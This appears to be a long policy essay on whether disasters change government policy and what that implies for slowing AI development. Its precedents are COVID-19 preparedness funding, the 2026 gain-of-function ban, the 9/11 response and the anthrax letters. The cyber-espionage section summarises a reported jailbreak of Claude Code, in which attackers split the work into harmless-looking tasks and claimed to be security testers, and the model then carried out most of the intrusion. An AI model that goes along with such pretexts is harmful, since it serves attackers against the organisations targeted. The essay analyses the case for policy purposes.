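COVID-19 killed around seven million people by the official count (UN Geneva, 2025), and estimates of excess deaths are at least twice as high. The American Public Health Association (APHA) puts the US toll at 1.2 million. That many deaths might be expected to prompt heavy spending on preventing another pandemic, and the White House did ask for the money.

In March 2021 President Biden proposed $30 billion over four years to protect Americans from future pandemics. By August, Democrats in Congress were considering major cuts to the proposal, according to Common Dreams (2021). In September the White House published a $65.3 billion plan and asked for at least $15 billion immediately, according to ASCP's *Biden Administration Seeking $65B For Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). Officials compared the effort to the Apollo moon missions. One campaigner told The Hill,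 in *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*, that it would be just "a smart unfunded mandate" without funding.

The first House version of Build Back Better, Biden's main spending bill, contained $51.8 billion for public health and pandemic preparedness, according to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021). Negotiators then cut the bill from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. Fox News' *Biden's Build Back Better plan calls for 185 times more spending* found only $3 billion for pandemic preparedness in the new text, against $550 billion for the climate. The law that grew out of the bill, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, had no pandemic preparedness programme. A commenter on Soares's post thought the preparedness lobby had enough allies in the administration to get the money onto the agenda, but too little power to defend it against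 competing interests.

The White House tried again in March 2022 with a request for $88.2 billion over five years, set out in *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022). Congress did not provide the money, and it also refused to pay for much more of the ongoing response to COVID-19. Semler, in *A timeline of Biden punting on pandemic relief*, lists four emergency requests in 2022, the first for $22.5 billion and the last for $10 billion, all of which failed. Biden dropped one of them in May because it would have slowed aid to Ukraine. On 18 September he said on television that "the pandemic is over", and eight days later the Senate majority leader took the third request out of a spending bill.

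In December 2022 Congress passed a set of pandemic measures, including help with student loan repayment for infectious disease doctors. The package had no major new money for preparedness, according to Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022). Tom Frieden, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), welcomed it but feared that people would think Congress had "checked that box". One of the larger increases was $150 million for public health infrastructure, according to Federal Budget IQ. That is less than 1 per cent of what the March request would have provided in an average year.

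Health departments did receive a bigger sum in November 2022, when the CDC announced $3.2 billion in grants, but $3 billion of that came from money Congress had approved during the emergency. Legislators who wanted to strengthen public health had their best chance while the emergency lasted, and most of that chance had passed before anyone had finished a plan.

### Masks, air, sewage and vaccines

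Some of the practical measures fared less badly than others. The September 2021 plan included $3.1 billion for better protective equipment and $2.1 billion for refilling stockpiles and securing supplies of drug ingredients, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Biden Administration Outlines $65.3-Bn Pandemic Preparedness Plan*. The national stockpile of emergency medical supplies instead got a somewhat larger ordinary budget, $965 million for 2023.

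Wastewater monitoring did better. The CDC set up a national system in September 2020 and kept it running after the emergency. Infected people shed virus into the sewers, often before they take a test, so a laboratory can detect an outbreak by sampling sewage. The system was fairly cheap, and the public didn't have to do anything.

Governments did much less to clean indoor air, which requires changes to millions of buildings. In 2023 ASHRAE, the engineering society that writes the main American ventilation standards, published a standard for reducing airborne infection. It is voluntary for building owners unless a local authority makes it part of the building code.

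Vaccines are the oddest case, because they were the great success of the pandemic and the US government still abandoned part of its work on them five years later. In 2023, the Biden administration committed $5 billion to a new generation of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. In August 2025, under President Trump, the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. In *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026), the Atlantic Council urged Trump to restore the White House's capacity for biodefence and update national strategies.

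This is a poor record, and Soares was close to right about preparedness. His critics objected that nobody had shown how hard anyone tried. Failure after little effort would be weaker evidence than failure after a lot of effort. One commenter asked for a list of the failed campaigns, or even of policy papers, and pointed out that smaller amounts of funding were still getting through. The commenter had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic and came away thinking that influencing the government was easy, effective and neglected.

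### The Pandemic Agreement

The main international response was the World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement. After three years of negotiation, member states approved it on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and formally adopted it the next day. The United States had left the talks that January.

The agreement doesn't bind any country yet, because governments can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens (WHO, 2026). The annex is meant to ensure that countries quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and that they get a fair share of the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from this material. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year.

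In July 2026 the African countries and the European Union put forward rival designs. Both include binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the remaining disputes over where laboratories should keep the samples and data, on what conditions they may pass them on, and when a company's obligation to share benefits begins. A September round ended without consensus, though *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates thought they were getting closer. After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) repeated the aim of finishing by May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began.

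The two conventions after Chernobyl took five months. The Pandemic Agreement also had an established international agency behind it, so that can't explain why the conventions were faster. The difference seems to come from what each treaty required. Governments gave up little by promising to warn and help each other, but the Pandemic Agreement's annex has to settle who gets scarce medicines in an emergency and what companies owe in return, and governments have real reasons to disagree about that. A treaty limiting the training of AI models would divide something governments value even more. This evidence suggests that creating an international agency for AI in advance would help, but would not make such a treaty quick.

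### Gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2026

Soares's own test has had a more surprising result. Before the pandemic, the United States stopped funding some gain-of-function research and then started again. It has now gone further than it did the first time.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | After safety lapses at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. |
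| December 2017 | It lifted the pause and began to review risky proposals one at a time. |
| May 2024 | It announced broader rules for reviewing such research, to take effect a year later. |
| May 2025 | President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research and asked for a new policy within 120 days. |
| July 2026 | It issued the new policy, which bans federal funding for such research. |
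| November 2026 | Agencies' detailed guidance on the new policy fell due. |

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced the ban in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The NIH director called the ban the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy was almost eleven months late. The 2025 suspension stayed in force during the delay and continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and set up a review system.

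The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven forbidden outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. An experiment counts as dangerous if it has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". An independent board reviews borderline projects. A researcher who discovers that a funded experiment may meet this definition has to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

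The policy also has large gaps. It does not ban privately funded research, and according to a footnote, stopping all such work would take further legislation. Universities that receive federal money for life sciences are only required to report risky work that they fund in other ways. The policy "encourages" other countries to stop but provides no means of making them.

Scientists disagree about whether the ban covers the right things. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some who want tighter regulation fear the ban's vague wording will cause confusion. One of them is Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules and thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes him and adds that about 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold.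 Roughly half concern tuberculosis, which is an unlikely source of the next pandemic because it spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to frighten people away from infectious-disease research altogether.

### Which side the ban supports

After Soares published his post, a commenter asked whether he would change his estimate if the government restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. It didn't, but Trump's order came about two and a half years later. Another commenter had warned that activists outside effective altruism usually allow six to ten years for a major reform. By that standard, Soares declared failure much too early. He was right when he wrote that the government "continues to fund" the dangerous research, but official policy is now to stop funding it.

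The dates in the table also support him in one respect, because the size of the disaster did not determine how quickly a pause followed. In 2014, a few embarrassing laboratory accidents that killed nobody led to a pause within months, whereas a pandemic that killed millions took five years to lead to another.

Blame explains the difference better. In 2014 everybody knew which laboratories had been careless. After 2020 many scientists thought the virus had passed to people from animals, while others suspected a laboratory in Wuhan, and American officials did not agree on a culprit. But in April 2025, a few weeks before the order, the Trump White House turned a government website about COVID-19 into a page arguing that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. The restriction came soon after a government that blamed laboratories took office.

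This fits lc's theory fairly well. In 2022 lc explained the lack of restrictions by saying that COVID-19 did not come from an American gain-of-function laboratory and that the public saw no reason to hold such laboratories responsible. A change in what officials believed was enough to bring restrictions, without a new disaster. It also means that years can pass before anyone acts on an event, and that whoever is in power by then will decide what it was a warning about.

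The argument about the virus's origin never really ended. On 29 July 2026, the day after the NIH announced the ban, Anthony Fauci, who had led the government's infectious-disease institute during the pandemic, appeared before a Republican-led Senate committee. He invoked his right not to incriminate himself in response to dozens of questions, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). One commenter on lc's post expected a similar dispute after an AI disaster, with several competing accounts of what went wrong and many powerful people interested in promoting the ones that did not call for regulation.

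### Paying for safety and forbidding danger

Soares's fourth step combines governments' failure to fund the useful work with their failure to stop the harmful work. A commenter on lc's post had already pointed out that restrictions cost a government less than preparations do, and the two have fared differently since 2020.

The United States largely failed to pay for preparedness, but it did eventually impose a ban on funding. Money for preparedness has to compete every year with other government priorities, as it did with climate programmes in 2021 and Ukraine in 2022, and a politician who wins it has nothing to show for it if no pandemic comes. A later government can also end the work by cutting the budget, as happened to the mRNA vaccines, whereas a ban on funding stays in place until somebody makes the effort to remove it.

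A limit on training AI models would also be a restriction, so the missing $88.2 billion is weak evidence that a disaster wouldn't lead to one. It is better evidence about other measures people would want after an AI disaster, such as protecting water systems from hackers, paying public experts to test models, or funding research into misalignment. Governments may promise these measures in the first months and then forget them.

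The ban on gain-of-function research did hurt some laboratories, and the American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, protested that it would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. But no large industry depended on the work, as one does on AI. Soares draws this contrast in his third step, and nothing since 2022 has weakened it.

The government stopped the research by refusing to fund it, which would not work on frontier AI developers because they don't depend on public grants. To halt their training runs, a government would need a new law or an existing emergency power. In biology, Congress has not yet passed the law that would cover private research.

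The policy restricts dangerous biology but allows purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution of concern takes part. The restrictions apply once a project makes or modifies one of those agents in a laboratory. There are decent reasons for the exemption, since a computer model can't infect anyone and much of the work is useful. For AI itself, officials will only convene a group to monitor progress, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), although the administration had warned a year earlier that AI could help malicious people make pathogens.

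### The size of the emergency response

Governments closed schools, businesses and borders within weeks in 2020. In March, Congress passed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, and its emergency laws eventually came to around $4.6 trillion. The whole $65.3 billion preparedness plan would have cost about 1.4 per cent of the $4.6 trillion total. In 2019, a prediction that democratic governments would order most of their citizens to stay at home would have sounded as fanciful as a prediction that AI development will halt sounds now.

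Sceptics can answer that these measures were aimed at a pandemic already under way. Governments are much better at fighting a present danger than at preventing a future one, and the claim about warning shots depends on prevention. This is a good answer, but the distinction is less clear for AI than for a virus. If criminals were using a particular model to attack hospitals and the attacks continued, taking the model offline would be part of fighting the present danger. A government that could close every restaurant in a city could presumably do that the same day.

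Restaurants reopened once the danger seemed to have passed. An emergency order against one model would probably end the same way, once its developer had repaired the safeguards. The order would limit only the model's release, and only temporarily. To slow development, someone would have to turn it into a lasting rule about more capable models before the public lost interest. Similar attempts to make lasting rules during the pandemic failed, and most of them came after the first relief laws had passed.

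Some critics of Soares thought he had picked one bad example and ignored the good ones. One cited the response to 11 September, the repair of the "Y2K" fault before it could disrupt computers in 2000, US funding to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and the tracking of dangerous asteroids. Governments acted on several of these threats before anything terrible had happened. The same critic listed conditions that make action more likely, including danger to the decision-makers themselves, sudden harm, a good story and options that are ready to use. COVID-19 met some of these conditions poorly, since it spread over months and years and officials had few finished plans for preventing the next pandemic.

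A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a government would have to perform better than any government ever has. In the defender's view, COVID-19 mattered because it tested whether outside advisers could bring about such an improvement, and the advisers did not even get governments to do as well as they had on Y2K. The defender said Soares would therefore put more hope in companies, but agreed that companies are also far from perfectly rational.

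This reply makes the argument harder to defeat, but it also changes the conclusion from the claim that governments wouldn't act after a disaster to the claim that they wouldn't act well enough to prevent a misalignment catastrophe. Someone could accept the reply and still expect a disaster to slow AI development by several years. Soares's title is about the "picture" as a whole, so he may never have meant to deny that. People who quote him to show that governments would do nothing are claiming more than his argument supports.

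### How much of the case survives

COVID-19 did change policy, contrary to the simplest version of this argument, in which even a huge disaster changes nothing. The United States has stopped funding a kind of research that it funded throughout the pandemic, largely because its leaders came to blame that research. COVID-19 is also a weak guide to a disaster that a company's own product causes in public. If a delivery company's robots began to attack people, it would not take five years to work out whom to blame. COVID-19 is a much better guide to a pandemic that somebody makes with the help of AI, since investigators would again have to find where the virus came from, and would also have to show that AI was involved.

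The delay still supports the case that a disaster would change little. The first firm restriction came five years after the start of the pandemic. That may be normal in politics, and it is tolerable in virology because the experiments of 2025 were not vastly more dangerous than those of 2020. But five years is most of the history of the modern AI industry, and ChatGPT did not exist five years ago, at the end of 2021. If the response to an AI disaster took as long, it would apply to systems that nobody had in mind when the disaster happened.

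Soares's comparison of interests also still holds. The restriction on gain-of-function research threatened few jobs and little profit, yet it needed a pandemic, a new president and a contested theory that the virus came from a laboratory, and it covers only research that the government was paying for. The administration has asked officials to explore rules for privately funded gain-of-function research, which could need an act of Congress. If Congress passed one, that would count against Soares, because it would restrict private work in response to a past disaster, which is much closer to what a limit on AI development would require. If Congress can't restrict a handful of laboratories, it is unlikely to restrict the AI companies, unless the public already blames them for the disaster.

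## The case that a disaster would expand security powers, and the response to 11 September 2001

Congress would not provide $88.2 billion over five years to prevent another pandemic, although the last one had killed 1.2 million Americans. After terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, American governments raised their spending on domestic security by about $75 billion a year. People who give the third answer think the response to an AI disaster would be more like the response to 11 September, at least if the disaster were deliberate. They expect governments to act quickly and spend heavily, but on pursuing the attacker and buying better AI for defence. The chain then breaks at its fourth link, because development continues despite government action, perhaps faster than before.

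### The need for defence

*Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, suggests that AI companies might respond to a disaster caused with AI by arguing for more capable AI. In its example, a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. The companies might say that the real danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, so the public should "let us rush ahead" with a system for defending against pandemics. If the terrorist had jailbroken the model (tricked it into ignoring its safety training), the companies could add that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick. The website's writers campaign for a halt to frontier development, so these are an opponent's guesses, which the writers admit may be too cynical.

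Anthropic has already made an argument of this kind about a real attack, a hacking campaign in 2025. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company says it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it. It concluded with high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few.

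The hackers picked the targets themselves and built a framework that used Claude Code to attack them. Claude's training should have made it refuse, so they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it worked for a security firm that was testing its defences. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit their weaknesses, collected passwords, and copied out private data, which it sorted by value to a spy. It did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people had to make perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes made mistakes, such as inventing passwords or presenting public information as a secret it had uncovered.

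Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and improved its detection methods. It also asked, if people can misuse AI models on this scale, "why continue to develop and release them?" It answered that the abilities that help an attacker also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Its investigators had used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data the case produced.

This is a reasonable argument, although it comes from a company that sells the models. On its own, it supports only giving defenders the models that already exist. It justifies building better ones only if attackers would get better models even if Anthropic stopped. In this campaign the attackers used Anthropic's own product, so withholding it would have deprived both sides. But open-weight models are only about half a year behind the best public ones. If the frontier developers paused alone, attackers would soon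 have models as good as the defenders', and later better ones. The argument is therefore strong against a pause by one company or country, but much weaker against a pause that covers everyone.

The argument is also stronger for hacking than for pandemics. A defender can use a model to find a flaw in a program and, with luck, repair it the same day. A vaccine needs clinical trials, factories and people willing to take it, and a more capable model helps less with those. But after a pandemic made with AI, politicians might not care much about this distinction, since any promise of a faster vaccine would be popular.

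### The measures after 11 September

Within hours of hijackers using airliners as weapons on 11 September 2001, officials ordered civilian aircraft out of American airspace. Commercial flights resumed two days later. On 22 September, President George W. Bush signed a law that offered airlines up to $15 billion in compensation and loan guarantees.

The larger measures took longer, but most of them were in place within two years.

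| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2001 | Bush signs a resolution allowing military force against those responsible for the attacks and anyone who sheltered them. |
| October 2001 | Bush secretly allows the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without a court order. |
| 7 October 2001 | The United States and Britain begin bombing Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks, had its bases. |
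| 26 October 2001 | Bush signs the Patriot Act, which widens the government's powers of surveillance. |
| 19 November 2001 | A new law creates the Transportation Security Administration, which takes over airport screening from private contractors. |
| 25 November 2002 | Bush signs the law creating the Department of Homeland Security, which combines 22 agencies and opens the following year. |
| 20 March 2003 | The United States and its allies invade Iraq. |
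| July 2008 | Congress puts a version of the NSA's secret programme on a legal footing, in a provision known as Section 702. |

The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks. Its sponsors had introduced the final bill three days earlier, and it passed with little discussion, according to the Bridge Initiative's *Factsheet*. By comparison, the Kemeny Commission took seven months just to report on Three Mile Island.

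The response extended to Iraq, whose government had little to do with the attacks. Some American officials already wanted to topple that government, and the attacks gave them an excuse, according to the website If Anyone Builds It. If Anyone Builds It presents this as a reason for some hope, because politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could use a minor AI disaster in the same way, even if a fairly stupid system caused it.

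The precedent can support either side, and a lot depends on who has a plan ready. After an AI attack, intelligence agencies would have plans, staff and allies in Congress, and AI companies would have defensive products to sell. Campaigners for a halt also have proposals, but no department that could start carrying them out immediately.

### What the money bought

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, added up the costs of the first decade after the attacks. Federal spending on homeland security rose from $20.1 billion in 2001 to $75 billion in 2009. After inflation, it roughly tripled, an increase of about $50 billion a year. Intelligence work added $15 billion and state and local governments added $10 billion, bringing the total yearly increase to $75 billion. Including private spending and indirect costs such as airport delays, the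 extra cost over the decade passed $1 trillion. That total excludes the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which cost $150 billion in 2009 alone.

To judge whether the extra $75 billion a year was worth it, Mueller and Stewart multiplied three numbers:

*Benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × share of the risk removed*

They assumed that the security measures from before 2001, together with a more watchful public, removed 50 per cent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 per cent. They considered 45 per cent a very generous estimate, since the cheapest and most effective measures usually come first.

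On these assumptions, the new measures save $45 million for each attack that would otherwise have done $100 million of damage. It would take 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day, to justify spending $75 billion. For attacks as costly as 11 September, which Mueller and Stewart put at $200 billion, the spending breaks even at about one a year. For a nuclear bomb in a crowded city, with losses of $5 trillion, it breaks even at one every 30 years.

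The 45 per cent is a guess, and nobody can count the attacks that the new measures deterred. But the result for small attacks doesn't depend much on that figure. Even if the new spending had removed all of the remaining risk, it would have needed about 1,500 attacks a year to break even. The result for the worst attacks is less certain, because anyone who put the chance of a nuclear attack above about 3 per cent a year could justify the whole budget.

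Mueller and Stewart think officials habitually imagined the worst case without asking how likely it was. One federal scoring system gave a target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 points for the likelihood of one. Officials added the two scores when they should have multiplied them, so a target that nobody would ever attack could still rank near the top. A similar system for AI could lead officials to spend a great deal of money on frightening but very unlikely attacks.

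The spending also kept growing after the evidence for its original justification had weakened. Shortly after the attacks, intelligence agencies estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the United States. By 2005 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and other agencies had found no true sleeper cells.

Mueller and Stewart think none of this was inevitable, because voters have often accepted a restrained response to terrorism. In December 1988, for example, a bomb on an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killed 270 people on the plane and on the ground. The United States and Britain responded mainly with a criminal investigation, and later with charges against two Libyans and sanctions on Libya. An AI attack that killed a few hundred people might get a similarly restrained response. The third answer is more convincing for an attack that killed thousands.

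### Temporary powers

Congress put end dates on some of the most controversial measures. The results were mixed, but few of the powers disappeared on time.

| Measure | First end date | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the Patriot Act's temporary surveillance powers | End of 2005 | Congress made them permanent in 2006. |
| Wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones, and orders for "any tangible thing" | End of 2005 | Congress extended them repeatedly. They lapsed for a day in 2015 and expired in March 2020, except for older cases. |
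| Federal support for terrorism insurance | End of 2005 | Congress had extended it four times by the end of 2019. |
| Section 702 surveillance | End of 2012 | Congress extended it repeatedly until it lapsed in June 2026, but the surveillance continued. |

ProPrivacy, a consumer website, counts 14 temporary provisions of the Patriot Act that became permanent in 2006. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021), a report for Congress, covers the history of the others. Before 2001, investigators of foreign spies and terrorists could demand records from only four kinds of business, such as car rental firms, and they needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent. The Patriot Act let them demand any object or document if they told a court they wanted it for such an investigation. In 2013 the press revealed that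 the NSA was using this power to collect telephone records in bulk.

The end dates did have some effect. The 2013 revelations made it harder to renew the powers, and in 2015 Congress agreed to do so only with new limits. But even the final expiry in 2020 had an exception, because the powers still apply to investigations that began before then and to offences committed before then. According to EPIC's *PATRIOT Act*, federal agencies keep most of what the act gave them. (EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, campaigns against surveillance.)

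Section 702 lets the government collect the digital communications of foreigners abroad, which also brings in some Americans' messages. It lapsed for the first time in June 2026, amid disputes over warrants, President Trump's choice of intelligence chief and an unrelated election bill. The Speaker of the House had warned that about 65 per cent of the president's daily security briefing depended on it. Yet by mid-July, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found that Congress was in no hurry to renew it. A special court had approved the programme in March for another year, so collection could continue after the law lapsed, though no other court had yet tested whether that was legal.

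The Patriot Act's surveillance powers lasted partly because the people who used them every day asked Congress to keep them. By contrast, AI companies would want a temporary cap on training models to end, and hardly anyone in government would miss it. The history of the act suggests that new surveillance of AI users would outlast the emergency, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a limit on development.

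### The anthrax letters

Airliners were an ordinary technology before the hijackings and again a few weeks later. The anthrax letters, first mailed a week after the hijackings, are a closer parallel to an AI attack because they were a misuse of scientific work already known to be dangerous.

At least five envelopes of anthrax spores went to news organisations in New York and Florida and to two senators in Washington. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that five people died and 17 others fell ill. About 10,000 more people took antibiotics as a precaution. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one large sorting centre in Washington stayed closed for more than two years.

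The anthrax letters carried the date of the hijackings and the words "Death to America", so it was natural to suspect a foreign enemy. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, argued at the United Nations that Iraq had concealed biological weapons, and held up a small vial to show how little anthrax had shut down the Senate.

In 2007, after years of work on new genetic tests, the FBI traced the spores to a flask in the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist there who worked on anthrax vaccines, had produced the flask's contents and looked after them. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Department of Justice concluded that he had acted alone.

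No court ever tested that conclusion, and some people still doubt it. Sceptics, including prominent members of Congress, pointed to the FBI's long and mistaken pursuit of another scientist, Steven Hatfill, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the genetic evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The official account may well be right, but it depends on circumstantial evidence as well as genetics.

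### More laboratories and stricter rules

By the time the FBI had identified a source, the government had been responding to the letters for nearly six years. Part of its response was to restrict access to dangerous pathogens. The Patriot Act barred certain people from possessing the most dangerous ones, including people with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. A June 2002 law required every laboratory that held such pathogens to register, not only those that sent or received them, and required background checks on the staff.

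At the same time, the government paid for much more research on these pathogens. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the new biodefence research at $1 billion a year. Such work needs special laboratories. Those at biosafety level 3 handle agents that can kill people who inhale them, such as anthrax, and those at level 4 handle agents such as Ebola. The United States had five level 4 laboratories before the attacks and 14 a few years later. By 2008, 1,362 level 3 laboratories had registered with the CDC, according to The Scientist.

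The letters did not cause all of this growth. In a later report, GAO dated its start to the 1990s and said that it accelerated after the letters. Rhodes (2007) told Congress in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* that the growth was partly a response to the spread of new infectious diseases. Nobody had decided how many laboratories the country needed. Each agency built what it thought it needed and could get Congress to fund, and no agency was responsible for working out the total risk.

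If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attack came from inside a biodefence laboratory, and the government responded by building more such laboratories. If each person with access to dangerous pathogens had a one in 100,000 chance of misusing them in any year, then with 5,000 such people there would be nearly a 5 per cent chance each year that at least one would do so. With 10,000, the chance would be nearly 10 per cent. Background checks might halve the risk from each person, but that would only offset the doubling in the number of people with access.

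The rules about foreigners and convicts would not have stopped Ivins either, since he was an American government scientist with authorized access to the lab. The Department of Justice argues that his life's work had seemed headed for failure "absent an unexpected event". If he sent the letters to prevent that failure, the response looks even worse, because the letters worked and his field soon had more money than ever.

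Defenders of the expansion can reply that a country that expects another anthrax attack needs people who know how to handle anthrax, because someone has to develop vaccines and treatments. A smallpox vaccine that the government had funded for biodefence also proved unexpectedly useful in 2022, when mpox, a related disease, spread around the world. The expansion came with stricter oversight too, including programmes to check the reliability of laboratory staff.

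However, GAO found that no one had evaluated how well the reliability programmes worked, and that some of the oversight system relied on laboratories to monitor themselves and report their own accidents. Accidents were rare, but in 2014 federal laboratories potentially exposed their own workers to anthrax. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that the auditors still considered oversight fragmented. The response to the anthrax letters had enlarged the field, and 13 years later these lapses helped bring about one of the few real restrictions on it, the first pause in funding for gain-of-function research.

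More vaccines reduce the harm from an attack, while more laboratories probably increase the chance of one. Nobody has compared the sizes of these two effects, so it is impossible to say whether the country ended up safer. But the episode is good evidence about what governments do, because the government tightened control over who could handle a dangerous technology while paying for much more of it.

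### What this predicts for AI

In the earlier example of an extortion gang that uses an AI agent to shut down water treatment in several cities, investigators might find that a foreign government was behind the attack. If Congress responded as it did in 2001, it would pass a long bill within a couple of months, with much of the text taken from proposals that agencies had previously failed to get passed. Companies would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use their most capable models, as the Patriot Act made banks do with their customers. They might also have to keep records of what people asked the models and give them to investigators.

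Foreigners would face the strictest controls. In 2002 the United States began requiring men on temporary visas to register with the government if they came from any of 25 countries, nearly all with Muslim majorities. It did not formally end the programme until 2016. A similar programme after an AI disaster could bar citizens of rival countries from using frontier models or working at the companies that train them. The government already has some of the legal powers it would need, and in June 2026 it used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models.

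On the response ladder, these measures would be reporting duties and limits on release. Development would continue, and the state would probably take a larger part in it. Intelligence agencies could demand early access to new models without the usual safeguards, or pay for models of their own. They might do so in secret, as the NSA did with its interception programme, which stayed hidden for four years. A large AI project would be harder to hide because its data centres need a lot of electricity, but outsiders who can see a data centre can't see what is being trained there. Such a project could also raise or lower the later risk of misalignment, depending on how carefully the state ran it.

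Each agency that received a copy of a dangerous model would be another place where someone could steal or misuse it. Anthrax poses the same problem, but it may be worse for AI, because copying stolen model weights is easier than growing more anthrax from stolen spores.

After a disaster, AI development would be less certain to speed up than to continue. An extra $75 billion a year is a lot of money for a government, but private investors are already paying for a vast expansion of AI, so the state might help companies more by giving them land, electricity and exemptions from other rules. Security measures could also slow the companies down. Many of their researchers were born abroad, and a developer would lose some of its best staff if a security programme kept them waiting for clearance or sent them home.

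The attacks of 11 September are also poor evidence about technological races, because al-Qaeda had no technology that the United States wanted to match. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 is better evidence. It frightened Americans, although it hurt nobody and they already knew that Soviet rockets were advanced. Within a year Congress had passed a law that put large sums into scientific education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. If an attack showed that China had better AI than anyone had thought, the American response would probably resemble the response to Sputnik more than the response to Three Mile Island.

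### Disasters without an enemy

All of these predictions depend on there being somebody to pursue. Suppose instead that an AI agent running a power grid misjudges a winter storm and leaves a region without electricity for a week, and thousands of people die. The public could blame the company that made the agent, the utility that bought it and the officials who allowed it, but there would be no terrorists to bomb or foreign government to punish. Politicians would find it hard to present more AI as the answer. In this case nuclear power would be a better precedent than the response to 11 September.

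An attack could also fail to produce the expected response if the attacker came from inside the industry. If an employee of a frontier developer had used an unreleased model to make a pathogen, tighter checks on customers and foreigners would seem irrelevant. The anthrax case suggests that the timing of the discovery would matter a great deal. Investigators traced the spores to an Army laboratory only after the government had spent years expanding such laboratories, and the discovery did not reverse the expansion. If the public knew from the first week that a developer's employee was responsible, the developer would find it much harder to ask for money to protect everyone else.

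Defence might also fail. After 11 September, no attack of comparable size followed in the United States, so voters never had to ask why the new measures weren't working. AI attacks could continue month after month, as ransomware attacks do now. Each one would make Anthropic's argument less convincing, especially if hospitals and water companies were still going offline after buying the best defensive AI available. People might then conclude that the attacks would end only if companies stopped making the models. But they could also conclude that they needed stronger defences, and the companies would have better models to offer.

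## How often disasters change policy

In June 1910, floods struck most of Switzerland and killed 27 people. The authorities adjusted a few existing practices but otherwise carried on as before, according to Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold's *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* (2024). People arguing about AI cite Three Mile Island rather than these floods, even though the accident may have killed no one, because they believe it ended the building of American reactors.

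People seldom cite disasters that changed nothing as precedents, so the well-known cases make reform seem more common than it is. Suppose 100 accidents happen and ten of them lead to major reforms. If people remember eight of those ten but only four of the other 90, selection bias means that two-thirds of the accidents they remember led to reform, compared with a tenth of all the accidents. People would have remembered COVID-19 however governments responded, but Soares still chose it as an example of failure and his critics chose successes in reply, so we can't use either side's examples to estimate how common success is.

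To measure how often disasters change policy, researchers need to list every disaster of a certain kind, including the forgotten ones, and see what followed. Political scientists have done some of this, though mostly for floods, storms and shootings rather than for new technologies.

### Problems, proposals and politics

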